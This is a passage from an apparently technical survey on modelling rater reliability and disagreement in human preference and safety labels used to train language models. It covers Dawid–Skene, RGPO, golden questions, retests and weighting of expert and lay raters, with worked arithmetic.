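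*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes a two-layer model for raters whose errors are correlated. Raters belong to groups, and each group has a hidden label for every item, which may differ from the correct one. Members' errors relative to their group's label are independent, as are the groups' errors relative to the correct label. A group of 20 people with the same misconception therefore counts more like one rater than like 20 independent ones.

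Preference pairs fit the original model if the labels are "first answer better", "tie" and "second answer better". When the order of the answers is random, neither position is harder to judge, so a rater who is more accurate when the first answer is better probably has a habit of picking the first answer. The Bradley–Terry formula with a separate number for each rater, mentioned earlier, is an alternative. In the version in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the number runs from 0 for a rater who chooses at random to 1 for a fully careful rater. This version treats neither choice as simply correct, since even a fully careful rater sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer.

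### Training a language model on inferred preferences

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid–Skene model to prepare preference data for training. Its method, RGPO, runs EM on the three labels for a pair and drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie. It also scores each rater's reliability as the average of their chances of being right for each of the three labels.

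The reliability scores then determine how much each remaining pair counts in training. RGPO sets tie votes aside, weights the other votes by reliability, and computes the entropy $H$ of the split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. In the main version, the pair's weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh(1 - H)\right).$$

A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, and an even split gets 0.50. Divided pairs therefore still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones. When the weight was $1 - H$, which ignores evenly split pairs, the trained model did no better than one trained without RGPO on the one benchmark used for this comparison. Huang and colleagues attribute this result to the smaller weights, which they say weakened training overall.

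They trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs judged by 227 people, and a part of HelpSteer2 that preserves disagreement has 11,824 pairs. They compared three training methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives SimPO and IPO, with and without RGPO. Without RGPO, the methods used labels from a vote that counted every rater equally.

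The table gives win rates for Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref against older GPT-4 models on two automatically judged benchmarks. The length-controlled figure adjusts for judges' preference for long answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.61 | 30.28 | 36.90 |
| DPO with equal votes | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Same, without the pairs raters felt least sure of | 38.67 | 36.08 | 45.20 |
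| RGPO's pair weights only | 38.97 | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| RGPO's inferred labels only | 40.13 | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Full RGPO | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Most of the gain comes from the inferred labels. Over all models, datasets and methods, RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores. Fifteen of the increases were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO, which performed worst on the raw data. Llama scored 36.9 on Arena-Hard before any preference training, 6.1 after SimPO training on HelpSteer2, and 26.1 when RGPO was added.

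These results don't show that the inferred labels are more often correct, because nobody knows the correct labels. RGPO also treats more pairs as ties (29% instead of 12% on MultiPref), which left about 7,400 pairs for training instead of 9,200. Some of the benefit may come from leaving out close calls, which would not require knowing anything about individual raters. Dropping the pairs that raters felt unsure about helped less, but a closer control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

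The reliability scores are uncertain. On MultiPref they averaged 0.65, and most of the very low scores belonged to raters who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each of the six positions in its lists of ratings as one annotator. Since one position can hold ratings from many people, the gains on that dataset are weak evidence that modelling individual raters helps.

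### Questions with known answers, repeated questions and pay

Developers can measure reliability more directly by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. This method detects shared mistakes, which the Dawid–Skene model cannot. The two copying raters above, for example, would get about 30% of such questions wrong. But the estimates for individual raters are imprecise. If a rater is right 90% of the time, 20 questions measure their accuracy with a standard error of 7 percentage points. Developers can combine the two methods by fixing the probabilities $q$ for the known items at 0 or 1 and using EM to infer the rest.

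Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that such "golden questions" should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. If opinion on a question is evenly split, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the rater was careful, and if raters can spot the golden questions, they can be careful only on those. Their method picks the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and human experts can then check the selection. On most of six datasets, when the reward model was tested on the tenth of pairs it was most confident about, it matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time.

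They tested the idea with 90 people on the recruitment site Prolific, who chose the safer of two answers to each of nine prompts. Two of the nine prompts were checks, and any participant who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the participants, the checks were ordinary-looking golden questions. The other half saw the same two prompts with an added instruction to pick a particular answer.

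| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven, passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven, failed a check |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap is 11 points for golden questions and 7 for instructions. This 4-point difference fits the argument but could easily be chance, because with seven questions per person and 45 people in each group, its standard error is at least 5 points. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because both groups were offered it.

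Many preference pairs have no known correct answer, and an expert's opinion is a poor substitute for one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show why in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Suppose both the population and the expert would pick the first answer 60% of the time. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of such pairs, and someone flipping a coin agrees on 50%. On three of the paper's four datasets, telling careful raters from careless ones would take 100 to 500 checked pairs, even under favourable assumptions. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to relabel a large part of that week's work.

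They suggest showing raters some pairs twice instead. If careful raters repeat 95% of their choices, they stand out from raters who choose at random, who repeat 50%, however divided the population is. The 95% may be optimistic, since people in the small retest described earlier repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. That rate could come from careful people facing close calls or from people who paid attention about a third of the time. Repeated pairs also don't reveal consistent bad habits, since someone who always picks the longer answer would pass every time.

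Raters may adjust their effort to the measurement when developers pay for measured care. Liu, Cai and colleagues model a rater who weighs effort against a bonus for passing a test. More golden questions make the test more precise, so the rater can aim closer to the pass mark with little risk of failing. Extra questions therefore help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a bonus with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality, and calculate how much the company loses because it cannot observe care directly. At their theoretical rates, increasing the checks from 25 to 100 would cut that loss to about 25% of its former size under proportional pay, but only to about 42% under a bonus. These rates apply as the number of checks grows large, so they don't settle which scheme works better with only a few.

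### Sincere disagreement that looks like error

All of the Dawid–Skene model's estimates about raters depend on each item having one correct label. Suppose ten people judge a large set of conversations as safe or unsafe. All ten agree on 60% of them. On the other 40%, seven people hold one view and three hold the opposite one because their values differ, and nobody makes a mistake. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that "safe" and "unsafe" are equally common in both the agreed and the disputed conversations.

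EM starts by giving the majority's label a probability of 0.7 on each disputed conversation. The first maximisation step scores each of the seven at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% accurate and each of the three at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%. The expectation step then multiplies the evidence of seven supposedly independent raters against that of three, which makes the odds in favour of the majority's label

$$\left(\frac{0.88}{0.12}\right)^{7} \Big/ \left(\frac{0.72}{0.28}\right)^{3} \approx 67{,}000.$$

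From the next round on, the seven raters score almost 100% and the other three about 60%. A developer who removes raters scoring below 70% would drop all three, and the remaining panel would appear unanimous.

The model can also suppress the minority view more thoroughly than a majority vote does. Suppose a disputed conversation goes to two of the three minority raters and one of the seven majority raters. A majority vote gives it the minority's label, but the fitted model gives it the label chosen by the majority rater, whose estimated error rate is zero. Every conversation therefore gets the label that most of the whole panel would choose, regardless of which raters judged it.

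One reply is to use the model only for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a medical claim is true or whether a response breaks a clear rule. This is sound advice for two of the targets described earlier, fact and policy, but it rules out using the model to estimate a population's view or a label distribution. Huang and colleagues apply the model to helpfulness, which is partly a matter of taste. They say that their hidden "true preference" need not be objectively correct and only serves to combine conflicting ratings. But the method still lowers the reliability score of anyone who often disagrees with the panel, and removes or reduces the influence of pairs on which people differ. Convenience is not enough to justify this if the aim is to learn what people prefer. The restriction is also hard to apply to questions that mix fact and value, such as a safety question about how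 much risk is acceptable.

Another reply is to allow several groups, each with its own labels. The developer can do this by using the two-layer model for dependent raters without combining the group labels into one truth. In the example, all ten people are then 100% accurate by their own group's standard, and the disputed conversations carry two labels. The ratings contain evidence of the groups. If the three were making independent errors 40% of the time, all three would disagree with the majority on only $0.4^3$, or about 6%, of conversations, but they do so on 40%.

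This version needs more data, since each group needs enough members who judged the same items for the model to infer its label. The smaller group in the example has only two members, so the two-rater problem above would remain. This version also can't explain why a group exists. Three people who misread the guidelines in the same way would produce the same votes as three people with different values, but only those with different values have a claim to their own label.

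Golden questions, whose answers are already known, can help explain the three raters' score of 60%. If the developer draws these questions from the conversations on which all ten raters agree, the three will answer every one correctly, so carelessness cannot explain their score. They could still be misreading a rule that matters only in the disputed cases. To find out, the developer can ask them to explain a few of their judgments in those cases before deciding whether to retrain them or record their view.

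## When disagreement is noise and when it carries information

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from mistakes or poor task design, and signal when a task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experience. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can correct a careless mistake by majority vote, but should rewrite a confusing rule and may want to preserve a difference in values. The votes look the same in each case, so finding the cause takes further evidence, such as raters' explanations of a few disputed judgments.

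### Six causes of a split vote

A slip is a momentary error, such as skimming an answer or misusing the scale. One PRISM participant scored a reply that only repeated the user's message at 91 on one occasion and 50 on another.

An unclear item supports more than one reading. Suppose a user pastes in an essay and writes "fix this". One rater prefers the answer that corrects the spelling and another prefers the answer that reorganises the argument, but they would agree if they knew what the user wanted. Safety raters have the same trouble with sarcasm and hints. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers labelled the implied meaning of just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. Apparent disagreements often came from different but defensible readings.

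When a guideline is unclear, raters understand the item but not the rule for labeling it. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes a post that condemns men who insult their girlfriends and quotes the insults. Three raters called it inoffensive and two called it offensive. Adding a sentence about quoted material to the guidelines would settle most such cases.

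In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in DICES, where raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. They fitted simple rules to each rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters apparently judged the whole conversation, marking it unsafe when the user wrote something harmful even though the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts accepted such replies, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

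A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. One PRISM participant gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, the user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help.

People can also make up a preference on the spot when they care about something relevant but have no settled view. The presentation then decides what comes to mind. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to nearly the same request in different technical terms. The order of answers can matter too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or raters may favour the answer they read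 last. Showing some pairs in both orders would separate these explanations.

Finally, raters may have stable differences in values. Oesterling and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user argues that the Earth is flat. The chatbot responds kindly and then asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Experts can disagree in a similar way. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health chatbots, describes the disagreement among clinical experts as "framework-based and normative".

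The table shows what to expect from each cause when a developer repeats the measurement or changes it.

| Cause | Same rater judges the item again | Developer changes the wording or order | New panel judges the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | No consistent effect | Few raters make the same slip |
| Unclear item | Often keeps the same reading | Added context ends the split | Splits again |
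| Unclear guideline | Keeps the same reading of the rule | A clearer rule ends the split on all similar items | Splits again |
| Non-attitude | Answers unpredictably | Many choose "no preference" if they can | Splits again |
| Preference made up on the spot | May change if the presentation changes | Votes shift | Splits again under the same presentation |
| Difference in values | Gives the same answer | Split remains | Splits again along the same lines |

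A new panel would reproduce every kind of split except one caused by slips, so replication alone is weak evidence that people's values differ. The shape of the split doesn't settle the matter either. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an opposition index for graded ratings:

$$2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the three terms are the shares of raters at the low end, high end and middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ratings 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 score 0.80 and the ratings 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 score 0.64, although the second set has about twice the variance. The index therefore separates two opposed camps from a broad spread. But raters who guess between the two ends score as high as raters with firm convictions.

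Rewriting a guideline can also remove a split in the ratings by adopting one side's view. Oesterling and colleagues mention a principle that a model should encourage freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Any more exact wording has to favour somebody's idea of those values. Raters may then apply the new wording uniformly while still disagreeing with it.

Developers can test for random answering and order effects together by repeating pairs with the answers in reverse order. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. Raters were highly consistent, which counts against both problems. Inconsistent ratings could have come from either one, so repeating some pairs in their original order as well would help distinguish them.

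Weak preferences probably account for many of the changed choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s three-day retest, people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices but only 59% of their "slightly better" ones. That gap could be chance, since there were only 46 and 29 comparisons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers. Raters who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, which suggests indecision, although difficult pairs could cause both the rereading and the disagreement.

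### How far to trust raters' reasons

Interviews can reveal a misread rule faster than a statistical test can. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three raters scored how subjective each text was. The researchers then selected 220 texts on which one rater's score differed by more than 50 points from the average of the other two. They added 30 other texts as a control, had the raters score them all again, and interviewed each rater about what had influenced the scores.

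However, people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called "morning star" after the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

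This means that a fluent reason is poor evidence of a settled preference, but it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The justification page displayed only one answer, participants had little reason to suspect a trick, and some of their justifications matched the answer they had really chosen. A developer can check a stated reason against the rater's other labels. For example, a rater who says that changing the subject is never acceptable should have marked other replies that change the subject as unsafe. The rules that Oesterling and colleagues fit to labels serve the same purpose and don't require asking raters anything.

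### The argument that many ratings are not preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They start from sixty years of survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were often so weakly related that many seemed to have no opinion. Later researchers found that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that offering "I don't know" as an option changes the results substantially.

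Research on decision-making has found that even when people have relevant values, the form of a question affects which ones they apply. People may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the options separately. They also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four classes. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, because such ratings contain no information about values. Constructed preferences, which raters make up on the spot, contain some information and require better questions. Measurement artefacts, such as a high score for an answer the rater evidently did not read, require a better task or better screening. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training, and for these the researchers recommend methods that preserve differences between people.

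An analysis of PRISM data found 683 accidental retests, in which one participant had rated two exchanges with nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points, which the analysis counted as inconsistent. But the replies matched in only 65 of the 136, so in the rest the participant may have had good reason to give different scores. A robustness check in the same paper, at the same similarity threshold, counts 43,933 pairs and finds 55% inconsistent, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on which pairs are counted.

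The researchers then read and classified only the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artefacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk were non-attitudes, largely because the researchers treated content that nobody could plausibly have a preference about as evidence of a non-attitude. They also did not require the earlier conversation to match. One participant gave 100 and then 50 to a polite reply to a thank-you message, which might be reasonable if the advice before it was better the first time. The 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

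PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on similar ones. They found seven pairs, which gave 673 comparisons across 100 raters. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of comparisons on these pairs, the rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In the other four pairs, they judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful, but in 7.9% of comparisons the rater scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. One rater gave 100 to a mild description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic version.

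The researchers attribute large differences between a rater's scores for equivalent prompts to wording, but ordinary inconsistency could produce nearly as many. If a rater's scores for an identical prompt varied normally with a standard deviation of about 15 points, about 16% of repeated scores would differ by more than 30 points. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, a shared shift that suggests wording affected the scores. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so their averages don't support a wording effect, even though 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Repeating some prompts word for word would have shown how much scores vary when the wording stays the same.

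### What happens when inconsistent raters leave the panel

The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The measure of inconsistency behind these figures differs from the comparisons of similar prompts. Three language models assigned prompts to harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

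$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of the rater's scores, picked at random}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but a careful rater could also have a high ratio. Suppose two people each score six prompts about privacy and six about weapons, and each theme has three textbook questions and three requests for working instructions. The first person gives every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10, so their ratio is 0. The second gives every textbook question 10 and every request for instructions 90, so their ratio is about 1, even if they would give the same scores a month later. The ratio measures how much someone judges by topic, and only a retest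 could show whether their judgments are stable.

The two effects also look smaller in the detailed results. The 13 points are the difference in harm scores between raters below and above the median ratio, with the more consistent half scoring higher. Removing either half moves the panel's average by half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

To label each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority, counting a prompt as harmful if it scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so removing the less consistent raters flipped about 11% of labels. The published 18.6% is close to the sum of the two counts (28 of 150). Removing half the raters at random would also flip some labels, so the effect of consistency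 is probably smaller than 11%.

Even a smaller effect matters, because the filter would change whose views count. The inconsistency ratio correlates at −0.65 with a rater's average harm score, so removing people with high ratios mostly removes lenient raters. This improves the data if their leniency reflects carelessness, but if they have considered the prompts and think most are harmless, it makes the panel stricter by excluding that view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter is less likely to remove a particular social group. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

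### Evidence that differences between raters last

The opposing view is that variation in labels reflects stable differences between people. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested this with four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer in writing. A program learned to recognise each person from their answers to 250 items, then tried to identify them from their answers to 250 new ones. It was right 57.3% of the time with one answer and 96.4% with the average of 50 answers, compared with 25% for guessing.

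The result shows that individual patterns carry over to new items, but much of what carries over may be writing style. One of the four raters wrote the longest explanations and another used the most words like "might", and these habits could identify them even if they agreed on every label. The raters also used the labels in different proportions, but someone who always misunderstood the same instruction would be easy to recognise too, so a stable pattern does not necessarily reflect a difference in values.

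Raj's correction for how people use a rating scale is more direct evidence, because it predicted PluriHarms scores better than a single conversion for everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues found high inconsistency in the same dataset, but the two findings are compatible. If a rater's individual scores vary by 15 points from one occasion to the next, their average over 150 prompts varies by only about 1.2 points. A rater can therefore be reliably strict or lenient overall even though any one of their scores is a poor guide to their opinion of that prompt. Higashi's study of faces, artworks and odours found that raters had lasting individual tastes, beyond differences in strictness, in some domains but not clearly in others.

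Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the majority labels of each demographic group in DICES. Rules found in only one group's model tended to apply to the conversations on which that group disagreed with others. This makes the differences easier to interpret, but the rules describe a single panel. A developer would need to see the same differences in a second panel from the same groups before treating them as lasting. Even then, the groups might only be reading the instructions differently.

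Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the possibility that raters interpret the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could give the same answers in every retest. Their disagreement would be consistent and sincere, but it would not be about the quality the developer meant to measure. Retests can therefore rule out random answering but not differences in interpretation. To detect those, a developer has to define the word more exactly and see whether the disagreement remains, or ask raters what they took it to mean.

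Some of the inconsistency may be inattention, as critics of the non-attitude argument suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persists among raters who pass attention checks. This is only partly convincing, because a rater can pass a few obvious checks and still skim later prompts.

### Distress as a possible shared influence

Raters who work under the same conditions could share a temporary influence that looks like a stable preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. In one example, distress affects 20% of ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer. The overall rate of choosing comforting answers then rises from 50% to 53%, and their Bradley–Terry score rises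 by 0.12 relative to the alternatives. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would make the 53% estimate more precise but would not bring it back to 50%.

These invented numbers show how the mechanism would work. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. However, anyone with rater identifiers and timestamps can test the hypothesis. If it is right, individual raters should drift towards comforting answers as they see more distressing material. Stable choices, after allowing for changes in topics, models and guidelines, would count against it. A replication would need raters who work under different conditions, because a new panel from the same contractor might be under the same strain.

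### Majority labels, dropped items and the three closest ratings

Developers rarely run any of these tests before cleaning their data. They usually take a majority label, which handles slips well because independent mistakes seldom outnumber correct answers, but handles the other causes of disagreement less well. If most raters misread a guideline, the label records the misreading, and if most have no opinion, the label is nearly random. When values differ, the label omits the minority's judgment. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe, and that group-specific rules could describe a sizeable share of these conversations.

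Dropping split items can be worthwhile because it keeps doubtful labels out of training, where errors on close calls can be especially damaging. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. The models learned almost nothing useful when the reversed labels belonged to the pairs with the smallest difference in reward score, but most of the signal survived when they belonged to the pairs with the largest difference.

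But with only a few raters, this filter often misses contested items. Suppose 60% of the population prefers A to B. Three randomly chosen raters will all agree $0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 28\%$ of the time, and in 23% of those cases they will all choose B. The filter therefore keeps more than a quarter of such pairs, some with the minority's answer as the label, and discards the rest along with the evidence that people disagree about them.

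Dropping these items may also leave models badly prepared for questions without a single best answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings per item on answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Reward models and language-model judges matched the human ratings less well when people's preferences diverged over answers of similar quality. Filtering is only one possible reason, but a model cannot learn from removed items how people's opinions differ.

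Wang and colleagues applied several filters in a row to HelpSteer2-Preference, as NVIDIA later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. They first kept the three closest ratings for each pair, on the same scale from −3 to +3. They then dropped 10% of pairs because those three ratings spread over more than two points, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the last. The researchers present the final figure as a sign of good reliability.

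Selecting similar ratings would raise kappa even if the ratings were random. Suppose five raters choose between two answers by flipping coins. At least three of the five always match, so the three closest ratings agree on every pair and kappa is 1. The effect in HelpSteer2-Preference was weaker, because raters had six levels to choose from and many pairs had fewer than five ratings. Still, the kappa of 0.489 better measures how well the raters agreed.

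The procedure can also drop pairs on which raters disagree mildly and keep pairs on which they disagree strongly, the reverse of what one might expect. Ratings of −1, −1 and +1 average to about −0.3, which rounds to zero, so the procedure drops the pair despite a slight two-to-one preference. With ratings of −2, −2, −2, +2 and +2, it discards the two +2 ratings and keeps three identical votes of −2, so the pair enters training as if the raters were unanimous. If the population held those two views in a 60–40 split, repeated panels of five would produce a unanimous label for the majority's answer 68% of the time and for the minority's answer 32%.

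A developer who keeps every rating, with an identifier for each rater, can still undo such choices. Testing for the causes of disagreement can add little to the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5 to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. These repeats would identify raters who answer at random. Before deciding which split items to remove, the developer could then give some of them to a second group with clearer instructions and a "no preference" option.

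## How to weight expert and lay raters

Raters sometimes disagree because some know more than others, and counting every vote equally then wastes part of what the better-informed raters know. For questions with a correct answer, probability theory gives the best weight for each rater. Weights are harder to choose for questions of value, because it is unclear what would make one rater more accurate than another.

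### The best weights for questions with a correct answer

Suppose raters judge whether medical claims are true, and half of the claims are. A rater with accuracy $p$ judges any claim correctly with probability $p$, and raters err independently. By Bayes' rule, each vote for "true" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by $p/(1-p)$, and each vote for "false" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

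$$\log(\text{odds that the claim is true}) = \sum_{r \text{ votes true}} \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r} \; - \sum_{r \text{ votes false}} \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}.$$

If raters make independent errors and "true" and "false" are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a rater who is correct with probability $p$, whichever answer is right, is $\log(p/(1-p))$. The panel is right most often if it adds the weights of the raters who answer "true", subtracts the weights of those who answer "false", and answers "true" whenever the total is positive. The usual source for this result is Nitzan and Paroush (1982), *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*.

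With natural logarithms, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five unanimous 60% raters have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90% rater outweighs them, but is right in only 54% of disagreements with all five. Six have a combined weight of 2.43 and outweigh the 90% rater, who is still right in 44% of disagreements with all six.

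Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, analyze a panel with two raters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. An equal vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than using one of the better raters alone. With the best weights, the two better raters decide whenever they agree, the other three break ties, and the panel is right 92.7% of the time.

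Although a rater's weight depends only on their own accuracy, their influence also depends on the other raters' weights. With accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the 70% rater outweighs the other two combined and always determines the panel's decision. If the 55% rater improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority vote.

Safety ratings need one more term, the prior log odds, because unsafe items are rare. If 3% of conversations are unsafe, the log odds start at −3.48 instead of 0. A flag from a rater who is 90% accurate raises them only to −1.28, which is a 22% chance that the conversation is unsafe. Raters who judge one label better than the other also need a separate weight for each label. The Dawid–Skene model uses separate accuracies for each label and estimates them without known answers.

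### Uncertain accuracies and shared errors

Developers usually have to estimate $p$ from a short test. If a rater answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%. Their vote should outweigh those of two unanimous raters with 60% accuracy if their true accuracy is 70%, and those of eight if it is 97%.

Short tests can also produce absurd weights. A rater who is right 90% of the time will get ten out of ten on about a third of ten-question tests. The formula then gives them an infinite weight, and their vote overrides everyone else's. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, avoid this with a prior, as Pullin and colleagues do for the Dawid–Skene model. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, a rater with $k$ correct answers out of $m$ has a weight of

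$$\log\frac{k+1}{m-k+1}.$$

A rater who scores ten out of ten now gets a weight of 2.40, the same as a rater known to be right 92% of the time. A developer who knows that most raters score around 80% can build that into the prior instead.

Berend and Kontorovich compared these weights by simulating panels of five raters whose accuracies varied at random. Until each rater had answered about 60 test questions, putting the raw score into the original formula worked worse than a much cruder weight, the raw score minus one half. The corrected weight beat both throughout, but the simulation favoured it by drawing accuracies from exactly the distribution it assumes.

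More test questions do not help if raters share errors. Three independent experts who are each 90% accurate have a combined weight of 6.59, enough to outweigh 16 unanimous lay raters who are each 60% accurate. But if all three experts learned the same outdated guideline and always agree, they provide only as much evidence as one expert and should outweigh only five lay raters. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating such a group as a single voter, much as the two-layer model does, and weighting it by the accuracy of its decision.

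When raters' errors are related, agreement can even be a sign that they are wrong. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, at least one of three raters is wrong each time, though nobody knows which, so whenever all three agree, they are all wrong.

### Experts who estimate quantities

Some factual questions call for a number, such as how many people in 10,000 would come to harm by following a reply. Structured expert judgment is a family of methods for collecting and combining such estimates. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the best-known way of weighting the experts, Roger Cooke's Classical Model. Each expert gives ranges for the quantities of interest and for seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not. An expert earns a high weight if the ranges contain the true answers about as often as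 the expert predicted (calibration) and are narrow (informativeness), so giving ranges wide enough to always be right doesn't earn a high weight.

The evidence for Cooke's weights is mixed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early test at a technical training institution, in which teachers scored significantly better than students on technical questions. It criticizes later tests for comparing Cooke's weights with simple averaging on the same seed questions used to set the weights, and with the scoring formula from Cooke's own model.

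*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) avoids that problem by testing on new questions, though with simulated experts. With eight experts and 20 seed questions, performance weights reduced the penalty for inaccurate estimates by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. Tuning the weights for the best score on the seed questions put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing on new questions. A developer should therefore be suspicious of a scheme that gives one person nearly all the weight.

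Weighting is most useful when some raters are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to language models instead of people. Majority voting was competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when the group included unreliable ones.

### How expert and lay ratings differ on medical and mental health answers

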